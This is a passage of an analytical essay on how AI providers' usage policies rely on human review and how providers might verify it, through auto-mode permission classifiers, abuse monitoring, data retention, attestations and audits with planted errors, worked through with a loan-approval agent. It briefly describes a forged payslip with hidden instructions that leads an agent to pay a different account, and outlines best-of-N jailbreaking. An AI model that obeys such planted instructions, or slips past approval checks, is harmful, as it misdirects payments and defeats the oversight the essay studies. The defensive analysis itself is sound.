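Programmers could already avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage it can do, or by switching off all permission checks. Anthropic considered the sandbox safe but laborious to maintain, and switching off the checks unsafe in most situations. Auto mode was meant as a compromise between the two. Anthropic made it available to all users in July 2026 and the default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August. Business customers on the Enterprise plan and developers who use the API still have to turn it on themselves, according to Hyrax. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

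Anthropic has reduced human approval in its coding product while demanding more of it in its Usage Policy. The two positions can coexist because refusing a mortgage is more serious than deleting a temporary file. Still, the prompt data cast some doubt on the policy's reliance on human approval. A loan officer who handles 400 recommendations a day is in much the same position as a programmer on her four-hundredth prompt, and Anthropic's test suggests that the officer would miss most of the bad recommendations.

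OpenAI's policy also relies on human review but doesn't state how often an agent should request it. The policy requires review only for high-stakes actions, which at least lets developers leave out the trivial prompts that tire people. Google's tool is less selective, because its safety system may prompt the user to confirm a click on a cookie banner. An officer who has dismissed thirty such prompts is poorly prepared to review the one about the payment.

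### Steps, plans, stop controls and automated checks

The lender has to decide when its agent should call a person. The choice determines how long the three reviewers can spend on each request, if they do nothing else all day:

| What a person approves | Requests a day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 48,000 | 1.35 seconds |
| A plan for each file | 1,200 | 54 seconds |
| Every payout (800 approved loans) | 800 | 81 seconds |
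| Steps that an automated check flags, at 1 per cent | 480 | 2 minutes 15 seconds |

Step-by-step approval works when there are few steps and each can be understood on its own. A hospital pharmacist could reasonably confirm ten unusual doses in a shift. Approving each step clearly cannot work at the lender, and faster agents would make the problem worse.

**Approving a plan** lets the officer see more of the task at once. She might see "check the payslips, record the income, pay £5,000 to the account on the application form" and notice that the plan leaves out the credit report. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual prompts. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but a programmer may reject a safe plan because she wanted the work done differently, so the figure doesn't show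 how many dangerous plans people catch.

The officer also approves the plan before the agent has seen the documents. If a forged payslip contains hidden instructions to use another account and the agent follows them, it abandons the sound plan she approved. She needs a new approval request whenever the agent departs from the plan, and something other than the model has to detect the departure. Google offers a check for hidden instructions in screenshots, but developers have to switch it on.

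**A stop control** requires the least attention from a supervisor and suits work that someone can reverse. If the agent handles its 1,200 files over eight hours, it finishes 50, including about 33 payouts, in the twenty minutes that a supervisor might need to notice a fault. She can then stop further payments but has to try to recover those already made. Anthropic's rules for hardware address the same delay by adding limits that don't depend on the supervisor's reactions. Anthropic requires nothing comparable for software agents. Microsoft comes closer, asking for "strong technical controls" on what applications do, to prevent misuse beyond their intended purpose.

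**Automated checks that call a person for only some actions** need the least human attention, and on the figures from Anthropic's test they catch far more dangerous commands than tired people do. The classifier still missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. A tester with the average catch rate who then reviewed everything it let through would have caught about 16 of those 116, assuming they were no harder to spot than the rest. The officer never sees the actions the check misses, so the lender needs to sample the unflagged actions too.

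OpenAI and Anthropic require a human to review the loan decision, and a classifier can't replace that reviewer, however accurate it is. The lender can use a classifier to sort the other steps by whether they need human approval, and set a fixed rule for those that always do.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a programmer who runs three or four sessions of Claude Code at once in auto mode and looks in when necessary. When the agent's work affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing each item himself. He bases his level of review on who could be harmed, and most of the codes decide where oversight is necessary on the same basis.

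For the loan agent, the best place for a fixed rule is just before the payout. Google provides similar sample instructions, which tell the agent to fill in the whole form and ask for permission before the final click. But a model may not always follow its instructions. The lender would do better to put the rule in its payment system, so that the system rejects any transfer that lacks an officer's approval or whose amount or account number has changed since the officer approved it.

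Even this leaves 800 confirmations a day, or about 267 for each reviewer, and the testers' attention collapsed after 50. The lender could cut the number by letting the payment system release transfers that exactly match the amount and account the officer saw when she approved the loan, and asking her to confirm only mismatches. Under OpenAI's policy, the lender would then have to argue that her earlier review covered the payment as well as the loan decision.

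## What a provider can learn from its own traffic

Suppose two lenders buy the same loan tool and connect it to the same model. At one, an officer reads every file before a letter goes out, while at the other, the software mails the tool's answer straight to the applicant. The provider's code requires review at both, so the provider would like to know which lender is in breach.

### The argument from identical traffic

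There is a short argument that the provider can't find out:

1. The provider sees only what passes through its API, meaning the prompts that a developer sends and the outputs that the model returns.
2. Human review happens after the output has left the API, in the developer's own systems.
3. An application with a reviewer and an application without one can therefore send identical traffic.
4. So the provider can't verify from its traffic that anyone reviews the outputs.

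A provider sees slightly more than prompts and outputs. It also knows which account sent a request, when it arrived and how its own classifiers rated it. If the application is an agent, the developer's software sends the result of each action back to the model, so the provider sees some of what happened after earlier outputs. But the provider has agreed to keep none of some customers' content, so it can't study their prompts and outputs later.

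The provider can't see the review of the loan tool's recommendations, because the tool's contact with the API ends with the recommendation. In some other applications, the provider can see evidence of review. Anthropic makes Claude Code itself, so approvals and interruptions happen inside its own product. An agent can also ask for approval as one of its steps, and the officer's answer then goes back through the API. Google's confirmation field works this way, although the developer's software can fill it in without asking anyone.

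The third step requires only that the traffic *can* be identical. Two real lenders would seldom write the same instructions, and the careless one might tell the model to address the applicant directly. But the developer controls such clues. The careless lender could have the model write "for the loan officer's attention" on every recommendation even if it employs no loan officers.

The provider therefore can't verify human oversight from its traffic alone, because nothing it sees from the loan tool could prove that someone reads the recommendations. The traffic may still be useful evidence, since it may help the provider decide which customers to ask about their oversight even when it can't prove a breach.

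### How abuse monitoring works

All four providers run some form of abuse monitoring, which means checking customers' traffic for breaches of the code. Software does most of the checking, and people review a small part of what it flags.

On Azure, Microsoft analyses prompts and completions (the model's answers) for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of its code. If its algorithms flag a possible violation, Microsoft may capture a sample for a human reviewer, according to Microsoft Tech Community, the company's forum for technical staff. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a moderator's answer on a Microsoft help site, gives the retention period as up to 30 days (Singh, 2025). If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually lets the customer explain. Microsoft may learn more about the customer's reviewers from that explanation than from the prompts.

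OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. It also acts on reports from users, and its staff may review flagged content. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API for abuse monitoring and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts, answers and the classifiers' results.

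According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless it has agreed otherwise with the customer, needs them longer to enforce its policy or must keep them by law. Since June 2026, it has had a stricter rule for its most capable models, which belong to the Fable and Mythos lines. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models and sets a minimum retention of 30 days on every platform that offers them. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff have no access to the data by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

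Google's guidance for Gemini API developers in 2025 described a similar mix of automated checks and manual review, with a longer retention period of 55 days.

Anthropic gives a good reason for keeping data for weeks, which is that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets through, so a classifier has to look at many requests together. A missing loan officer is harder to detect this way, because a month of logs would show 1,200 files a day from both the careless lender and the careful one.

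The detectors also target other problems. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Activity on a stolen account may suddenly differ from the owner's usual use, but a loan file that no officer will ever open is ordinary business text. Microsoft's "patterns" are broad enough to include breaches of its oversight clause, but a classifier can detect a breach only if it leaves some sign in the traffic.

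### Customers whose data providers don't keep or read

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier store their files, and these are the customers most likely to have high-risk uses. The providers have made several arrangements for them, which differ in what the provider keeps and who can read it:

| Arrangement | What happens to the content | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: modified abuse monitoring | Microsoft stores no prompts or completions for monitoring | No reviewer at Microsoft |
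| OpenAI: Zero Data Retention | OpenAI leaves it out of the abuse logs | No one at OpenAI, except for images that may show child sexual abuse |
| OpenAI: Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI keeps it in encrypted logs | Automated systems, and people only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention, for investigating or preventing severe risks | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | OpenAI's staff |
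| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer can store it in its own cloud account | Automated systems and the customer's own staff |

Microsoft and OpenAI customers need approval to switch off the storage of content. In return, OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. OpenAI therefore relies more on developers' assurances when it no longer stores the content it would need to check them.

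Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had made business customers accept 30 days' data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while OpenAI was testing a system meant to spare its customers that requirement. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how automated systems examine related interactions on storage that the customer controls and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI's staff do not receive the content, even when the system flags it, unless the customer chooses to share it.

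Anthropic has since announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it is introducing in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention for their internal business applications. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic's automated systems send flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

This makes sense when a thief has taken a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to know and can act. It would work badly for human oversight, because if a detector found signs that the careless lender had no reviewers, the flag would go to that same lender. OpenAI's design would at least alert the provider, but the provider's staff couldn't read the prompts to check whether the alert was right.

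### Clues in the traffic

Providers often have to infer what an application is for. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would use automated and manual monitoring instead. Microsoft asks for a registration form only in certain cases, such as when a customer wants to use restricted models or change the monitoring.

A provider that can read the content of requests can usually work out what they are for. A request with three payslips, a credit report and an instruction to recommend approval or refusal almost certainly comes from a lender. The provider can then tell that the oversight clause applies, even if the developer has not noticed.

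The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sends with each request, may also indicate who will read the answer. "Summarise the reasons for the loan officer" suggests that someone will review it, and "Write to the applicant and tell her our decision is final" suggests that no one will. Neither is conclusive, because the developer may have written the first prompt for a pilot project whose officers have since moved to other work, and in the second case an officer may approve every letter before it is sent.

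The volume and timing of requests are of limited use for judging human review. The provider can count 1,200 files a day, but to work out whether each file gets 54 seconds or ten minutes, it needs the number of reviewers, which isn't in the traffic. If all the requests arrive at two in the morning, the lender is probably running them as a batch, but its officers could read the results later that morning.

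Tool calls, in which the model requests an action from the developer's software, are the best evidence of whether a person reviews the model's decisions. Suppose an agent recommends refusal and two seconds later calls a function named `send_refusal_letter`, too soon for an officer to have read the file. The provider sees the function's name and the result it returns, but not its code, so it can't rule out that the function only places the letter in an officer's queue.

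Traffic is even weaker evidence that a reviewer is present than that one is missing. If a function called `ask_officer` returns "approved", an officer may have read the file, or the software may have answered by itself, as it can with Google's confirmation field.

A provider could answer some of these questions from the developer's code, but it would have to ask the developer for it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, without observing the agent at work.

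### Anthropic's estimate of human involvement

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API between late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call in context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and judged, among other things, how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working and whether a person was involved.

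Claude classified 73 per cent of the tool calls as having a human in the loop in some way. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also take on more of the complex tasks.

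The 73 per cent figure is rough. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it was nearly always correct when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes identified a human where there was none. A conversation can contain text written by a person who isn't steering the agent, as when software uses a model to moderate users' messages. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound.

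The 73 per cent figure may also leave out some human review. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent which seems to act alone at the API "may have human review downstream that we cannot observe". The figure is therefore an upper bound only on the involvement that Claude could see in the context. The true share of actions that somebody reviews could be lower or higher, and Anthropic can't tell which from the same data.

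The sample also represents the loan tool poorly. The original tool only returns a recommendation, so it might make no tool calls and never enter the study. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and finance for no more than a few per cent. Because the researchers sampled calls rather than customers, a coding agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times. They couldn't connect separate requests into a session or tell real actions from tests. When Claude ordered a financial trade, for example, they couldn't know whether anyone executed it.

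The remaining 27 per cent of calls are not a measure of breaches either. "In some way" is a much looser standard than review by a qualified person, and most of the calls were low-risk, so Anthropic's policy did not require review of them.

Because Anthropic owns Claude Code, it can follow whole sessions there. The study found that new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic can therefore see its own users shift from approving actions to supervising them, but it has to guess how the lender's agent is overseen from one call at a time.

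### What a flag is worth

Suppose that a provider has 10,000 developers with high-risk uses, and that 1,000 of them have no human review. The provider builds a detector from the available clues. It flags 60 per cent of the developers without review, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Review in place | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
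| Total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,500 developers that the detector flags, 600 (40 per cent) are in breach. The share is this low, even though the detector is six times as likely to flag a guilty developer as an innocent one, because innocent developers outnumber guilty ones nine to one.

The flag is still useful. If the provider wrote to 1,500 developers at random, it would reach about 150 of those in breach, whereas writing to the 1,500 flagged developers would reach 600. But if it cut off everyone with a flag, it would punish 900 developers who had complied with the code. Developers without a flag may also be in breach, since 400 of those 8,500, or nearly 5 per cent, have no review.

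Now suppose both groups send identical traffic, without those clues. The detector can only respond to something they share, such as the payslips. If it flags 60 per cent of one group, it must also flag 60 per cent of the other, so it flags 600 developers without review and 5,400 with it. Of these 6,000, 10 per cent are in breach, the same share the provider expected before it examined the traffic.

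Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in general. Write B for "this developer has no review" and T for the traffic that the provider observes:

P(B given T) = P(T given B) × P(B) ÷ [P(T given B) × P(B) + P(T given not B) × P(not B)]

If the traffic is equally likely with and without review, P(T given B) equals P(T given not B). The two terms cancel, so P(B given T) equals P(B). A year of such traffic leaves the estimate at 10 per cent, just as a day of it does.

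In practice the provider wouldn't know any of the numbers in this example. To learn that its detector catches 60 per cent of the developers without review, it would need to have checked a group of developers' arrangements by some means other than traffic. Developers without review could also learn to mention a loan officer in their system prompts, and the detector might then catch only 20 per cent of them. In that case it would flag 1,100 developers, of whom 200, or 18 per cent, would be in breach.

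### Resellers, cloud platforms and open weights

So far the provider has had a separate account for each lender. If a software firm sells the loan tool to fifty lenders and sends all their files through its own account, the provider sees one customer. Suppose 45 of the lenders have officers and five don't. The system prompt is the same for all fifty, so it doesn't show which ones have officers, and unless the firm labels its requests by lender, the provider can't tell how many lenders there are. The firm may not know which lenders have officers either, because it can't see who presses the "approve" button on the screen it sold them.

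Cloud platforms add another company between the model's maker and the lender. Microsoft says it doesn't share customers' logs or content with the companies whose models it offers. Singh writes that OpenAI has no access to the prompts stored when customers use its models on Azure. So only Microsoft, not the company that trained the model, can monitor the lender.

Who handles Claude's data depends on the platform. In Microsoft's Foundry service, Claude runs on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, and Anthropic processes the prompts and answers, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and help site. When a lender uses one of the covered models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Anthropic also requires retention, but the stored data stays with Amazon or Google. Anthropic applies the same Usage Policy to all these customers, so the policy's human review requirement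 also covers customers whose data is not in Anthropic's own logs.

The maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may see none of the model's traffic. If a lender runs the model on its own computers, its prompts stay there, and nobody monitors them for abuse unless the lender sets that up. If the lender rents the model from a hosting company instead, the host may be able to see the traffic, but the maker still can't. The maker can require human oversight in the licence, but it would have to learn of a breach from someone else, such as a rejected applicant or a former employee.

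If a provider monitored its customers very closely, some might switch to such models. A careless lender has the most to gain from switching, but a careful one with strict confidentiality rules might switch too.

### The privacy cost of seeing more

The loan tool's traffic is mostly other people's private information. A bank statement can show where the applicant shops, which doctor she pays and whether she gives money to a church. A reviewer who investigates the lender could end up reading her file.

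Professionals with duties of confidentiality have a similar problem. A guide on the website of the Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, warns that abuse-monitoring logs may contain what users typed and that human moderators may read them. It adds that a provider may keep these logs even when a customer has turned off other data retention. A law firm that used a model to prepare advice could therefore expose a client's confidential information even if no one suspected the firm of misconduct.

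Keeping data longer reduces privacy, but it can help providers detect cyberattacks. Anthropic and OpenAI both argue persuasively that some attacks only become visible across many interactions. The case for longer retention is much weaker for human oversight, because a provider that kept the applicant's bank statement for a year instead of a month would learn nothing more about whether the officer had read it as required.

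A provider could learn more by linking API requests into sessions, and Anthropic calls for ways to do this that preserve privacy. The provider could then see how quickly an agent goes from a recommendation to a refusal letter, often from function names and times alone, without reading any payslips. But linking wouldn't help with the original loan tool, whose traffic ends before the letter goes out.

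For that tool, the lender would have to send additional data, such as how many recommendations its officers opened, how long they spent on them and how many they changed. These figures would reveal far less about any applicant than her bank statement does. But the careless lender could make them up, and the provider would have nothing in its traffic to check them against.

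## Prior review, attestation and audit

To check a lender's claims about its loan officers, a provider needs evidence from outside its own traffic. It can question developers before they launch, ask for a signed statement, read records of who approved what, or send in an auditor. OpenAI used to question every developer before launch but stopped in 2022.

### OpenAI's application review

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, it required developers to pass a "production review" before an application could go live. OpenAI asked who the end users were, how open-ended and risky the application was, and what the developer planned to do about misuse. OpenAI saw a human in the loop as one of several constraints that made an application safer, along with content filters and limits on output length.

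According to its changelog, OpenAI added "detailed case-by-case requirements" to its guidelines on 12 March 2021. Later that month, OpenAI reported more than 300 applications in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) and said developers had to adopt safety measures before production, "such as rate limits, user verification and testing, or human-in-the-loop requirements". Approval could therefore require human review but did not always do so. Developers could read the guidelines, but Tingiris warned in *Exploring GPT-3* (2021) that they would learn whether OpenAI would allow their application only by going through the review.

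The approval requirement applied to small projects too. According to Packt's *Going live*, an application counted as live once more than five people received its outputs, even if they were all colleagues. A developer who launched without approval could lose access immediately.

In its review form, OpenAI asked developers for a video of up to two minutes for each feature, including a test with an irrelevant or inappropriate input. It also asked how they limited risk and gave "humans-in-the-loop" as one example. OpenAI usually replied within two business days. In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI told a developer that a high-level summary of the system should be enough.

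For the loan tool, the video would have shown a screen with "approve" and "refuse" buttons, and the lender would have written that an officer checks every file. OpenAI could have asked how many officers there were and how many files they handled. It couldn't have learned whether the lender would still employ them six months later. But the lender would at least have had to think about review before it had any customers, when the design is easiest to change.

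OpenAI removed the review in stages. In November 2021, it ended the waiting list for its API and said it expected to keep streamlining the process (OpenAI, 2021). *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) describes the company as more confident in its ability to detect misuse and wanting to avoid "excessive friction". OpenAI had also found that limits on output length, which the review form asked about, had little effect on violations.

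From 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for OpenAI's approval. They could launch as soon as they had filled in a registration form and confirmed that their product complied with the policy. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer called this "a sort of self-assessment", and another worried about spending months on an app and learning only after its release that they had misunderstood the rules.

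Fifteen days later, OpenAI dropped registration as well. A developer quoted its explanation in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, which was that monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". That is believable for spam and harassment, which show up in the text and which a dishonest developer would be unlikely to include in a demonstration video. It is much less convincing for human review, which may leave no trace in the traffic.

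In February 2023, three months after registration ended, OpenAI published the policy that required a qualified person to review tailored legal and financial advice. By then, it had no form on which developers had to identify the reviewer. Developers who wanted to know before launch whether their product was acceptable had to ask informally. In the forum thread *API usage policy*, the developer of a medical application reported that OpenAI's legal department had reviewed and accepted the product but said that a disclaimer would not be enough.

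The providers' current advice to developers includes no approval step for ordinary applications. OpenAI recommends that a person review outputs "wherever possible" before anyone uses them. Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* recommends professional review for sensitive decisions and invites feedback but doesn't ask developers to submit anything.

### Microsoft's Limited Access registration

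Microsoft kept its form of prior review, called Limited Access, for longer. When it introduced the scheme for face recognition, it gave existing customers a year, until 30 June 2023, to get approval for their uses. It also applied the scheme to language models. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Launches Azure OpenAI* (2023) reported that developers had to describe their intended application before they got access.

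On the registration form, Microsoft asked customers to select a use case from those it allowed. It accepted only customers that it managed directly. Applicants were told to use their organisation's email address and to expect an answer in five to ten business days. For face recognition, Microsoft vets applicants, decides on applications at its "sole discretion" and may later ask applicants to verify their information again. On one form for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft also asked applicants to confirm that they had suitable measures to follow its code.

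Registration made some misuse easier to detect. Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* confined customers to the use cases they had selected, and they needed another form to add one. Microsoft's *Request access to Azure OpenAI Service for Azure Government Cloud* has a similar rule for American government customers. If a lender registers a tool for summarising documents and then uses it to recommend refusing loans, Microsoft can tell from the traffic that the use is unregistered, without finding out whether an officer reads its recommendations.

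Microsoft now requires less of its customers. According to its 2026 documentation, customers need approval to turn its content guardrails partly or fully off or to change its abuse monitoring, and they must register to use some newer models, such as gpt-5-codex. A lender that uses an ordinary model with the default settings may never have to describe its loan tool to Microsoft.

### Where prior approval returned

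OpenAI's November 2026 policy requires prior approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for intermediaries that give others direct access to its models. OpenAI may also grant exceptions to some of its other restrictions after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's "compliance commitments". It may set written conditions that apply only to that partner and use.

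OpenAI goes further in its contract with the US Department of War. It says it runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of its safety systems and has security-cleared staff "in the loop". It contrasts this with other laboratories that relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. The contract also rules out high-stakes automated decisions, a restriction that OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes as consistent with its wider principles. If a usage policy is too weak a safeguard for a defence ministry, the only apparent reason to accept one for a lender is that the possible harm is smaller.

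Anthropic has two programmes through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. For example, a security company can apply to have Anthropic's automatic blocks relaxed if they repeatedly interrupt its legitimate work. The programmes have eligibility criteria, but these don't cover how a lender reviews loans or how a hospital reviews diagnoses. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified reviewer for lending and diagnosis, but it has no approval step for either.

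The providers have brought back prior review mainly where one customer could do great harm. This makes sense if they can examine only a few customers closely, but it leaves out the lenders, insurers and employers to whom most of the oversight duty applies.

Approval before launch also goes out of date. A developer must submit a plugin for review to list it in the ChatGPT directory. But OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* explains that later changes to the developer's server reach users without a new submission, and that eligible updates need to pass only automated checks. A lender could therefore demonstrate its review screen to get approval and start bypassing it a month later.

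### What a signature is worth

An attestation is a developer's formal statement to the provider that it complies. OpenAI's short-lived registration form included one, and OpenAI's terms for apps inside ChatGPT still make the developer "represent and warrant" that the app follows its policies. For the loan tool, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic require no separate statement about reviewers. OpenAI's older business terms even let the customer decide whether human review was needed, requiring it to evaluate outputs "including by utilizing human review as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2023).

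Suppose a provider asks 10,000 developers to sign a statement that they have human review, and 1,000 of them don't. The 9,000 who do all sign, and so do 900 of the others, because they are careless or think a click counts as review. About 9 per cent of those who sign are in breach, compared with 10 per cent of all the developers asked. The 100 who refuse are all in breach, so the provider learns far more from a refusal than from a signature.

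An attestation would work better if it required specific facts. A manager can sign "We comply with the usage policy" without asking anyone, but one who has to write "three officers review 1,200 files a day and can change any result" may notice that three officers are too few. If she writes 34 instead, she can't later say that she misunderstood the word "meaningful", though the provider still has to find out that the number is false.

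### Audit rights, certificates and approval records

Providers' contracts give them some rights to check compliance, but none fits the loan tool well. OpenAI may review or test an app in ChatGPT at any time, but a test could show only what the app tells its users, not what happens in an office afterwards. Anthropic's older commercial terms include a duty to cooperate, which could cover a request for staffing figures.

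Microsoft's standard customer agreements have long gone further, allowing Microsoft to verify compliance at its own expense through an independent auditor. This clause is best known from disputes over unpaid software licences, and an auditor counting licences does not examine payslips. But because the code is part of the contract, Microsoft could argue that the same right covers a lender's human oversight.

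Independent bodies can also certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI systems. A certified lender has probably assigned responsibility for the tool and has a procedure for dealing with faults. The certificate doesn't show that officers catch wrong refusals, and none of the four codes requires certification.

Nor do the codes require a record of who approved each result. For the loan tool, a useful record would contain:

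- the tool's recommendation and the version of the tool;
- the name and role of the officer;
- the documents she opened, and when;
- her decision, with reasons if she disagreed;
- the time when the letter went out.

With these entries, an auditor could find letters that were sent before anyone opened the file, or an officer recorded as reviewing 400 files while she was on holiday. The lender's software must create the entries automatically, because an officer who fills in the log at the end of the day will mostly write what her manager expects. Even automatic entries can't prove that an officer read a payslip she opened.

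### When a spotless log is suspicious

Suppose an auditor takes 500 files from the lender's log and finds that the officers agreed with the tool every time. She believes that 2 per cent of the tool's recommendations are wrong and that competent reviewers catch half of those. She would then expect competent reviewers to have corrected about five of the 500 files.

The chance that any one file has no correction is 99 per cent. If the files are independent, the chance that none of the 500 has a correction is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. Reviewers also overturn some recommendations that were right, so a log without any changes is even less likely.

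The result depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong:

| Share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch | Chance of a spotless log if 2% are wrong | Chance of a spotless log if 0.2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.7% | 61% |
| One in ten | 37% | 90% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Suppose the auditor began with a 10 per cent suspicion that nobody reviewed the files, and the only alternative was competent review. A clean log would raise her suspicion to about 94 per cent if the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time, but only to about 15 per cent if it is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time. She therefore can't condemn a lender for a clean log without an independent estimate of the tool's error rate. She could get one by asking experienced loan officers to reassess a random sample of files without seeing the tool's answers.

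The files may also not be independent. If the tool makes most of its mistakes on applicants with maternity pay and the 500 files come from a week with few of them, a clean log is less surprising. She should draw the files at random from the whole year.

A lender that knows about this test can beat it by telling each officer to disagree once in every hundred files, so that the log shows the expected five corrections. The auditor would have to read those files to see whether the corrections made sense.

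### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Seeded errors give the auditor a stronger test because she knows which answers are wrong. If she plants ten, reviewers who catch half of such errors would miss all ten only about 0.1 per cent of the time. Ten planted files are therefore better evidence of whether anyone is reviewing than 500 ordinary ones, and the result doesn't depend on how often the tool is wrong.

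Measuring how often reviewers catch errors takes more files. If they catch 20 out of 40 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be between about 35 and 65 per cent. If they catch 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 per cent. The auditor should also plant some correct recommendations that look odd, because otherwise reviewers could pass by rejecting everything unusual.

An officer who misses a planted error approves a wrong refusal. To keep that refusal from reaching a real applicant, the auditor can use invented applicants, or the lender can hold back the letters until the auditor has corrected the result. Someone at the lender has to know about the test and may warn the officers. Spreading the planted files over several months makes a warning less useful, because the officers would have to stay alert the whole time.

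A provider could plant the errors itself, since it supplies the recommendations. It would need the lender's consent, because deliberately giving the lender wrong answers about real people would otherwise be indefensible. It would also need the lender's log to learn whether anyone had noticed the errors.

### The payment card model

Card companies already run a system of private rules and outside checks on a large scale. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which sets requirements for how businesses protect card data. The card companies' rules bind the banks that process card payments, and a shop that accepts cards is usually bound by a contract with one of these banks.

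Under Visa's and Mastercard's rules, a merchant that handles more than six million transactions a year on that brand's cards generally needs a yearly assessment by a qualified assessor, who may be an outside specialist or a trained member of its own staff. Smaller merchants can usually assess themselves with a questionnaire. Both groups sign an attestation of compliance. If a merchant fails to comply, the card company can charge the merchant's bank, which normally passes the cost on to the merchant.

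Much of this could apply to human oversight without a new law. A provider could require planted-error tests from lenders that make hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, and a detailed attestation from a housing charity that makes a few hundred. The software firm that sells the loan tool to fifty lenders could pass the requirement on to them, as the banks do.

The comparison is weaker in what the assessor checks. PCI DSS has twelve main requirements, with detailed tests for each, and an assessor can check whether a company encrypts stored card numbers. The assessor has no comparable test for whether an officer "meaningfully" reviewed a file. Before an assessor could test this, the providers would have to agree on measurable standards, such as the evidence an officer must see and the share of planted errors the officer must catch.

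Card companies also tend to hear about failures, because thieves use the stolen cards, banks notice the fraud and investigators trace it to a shop. A wrongly refused borrower usually just goes to another lender, so the AI provider never hears of the mistake. The card companies agreed on a single standard, and a shop can't easily give up both Visa and Mastercard, whereas a lender that dislikes one AI provider's audits can move to another provider or run an open-weight model itself.

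Even in the card industry, passing an assessment doesn't guarantee safety. The American retailer Target said it had been certified as compliant in September 2013. Later that autumn, attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from its systems. An auditor of loan officers would face the same problem, because the officers could do well on the day of the test and poorly afterwards.

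### Costs and who would pay

If a provider spent four hours questioning each of 10,000 developers with high-risk uses, it would need 40,000 hours, or about 23 full-time staff for a year. A large provider could afford that. Delay would probably concern it more, since a developer who has to wait two weeks may choose a competitor.

If an outside audit with planted errors takes ten days at £1,000 a day, it costs £10,000. Auditing all 10,000 developers every year would cost £100 million, and auditing a random 5 per cent would cost £5 million. The fee would be small for the lender, which spends £1.36 million a year on its 34 reviewers at £40,000 each. A charity that spends £3,000 a year on its chatbot would have a reason to shut the chatbot down if it had to pay for the same audit.

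In the card industry, the merchant normally chooses and pays its outside assessor, who therefore has a commercial reason not to be too strict. If the provider chose the auditors and charged every developer a small fee, that would remove the incentive and spare the charity a large bill, but developers of recipe generators would help pay for auditing lenders. The provider could instead charge only developers with high-risk uses, in proportion to the number of decisions they make, but some of them would then have a reason not to declare those uses.

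Random audits also have to deter lenders from saving money on staff. A lender that keeps three reviewers instead of 34 saves £1.24 million a year. If it has a 5 per cent chance of an audit each year, and an audit always exposes the understaffing, the expected penalty exceeds the saving only if being caught costs the lender more than £24.8 million.

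## How providers respond to breaches

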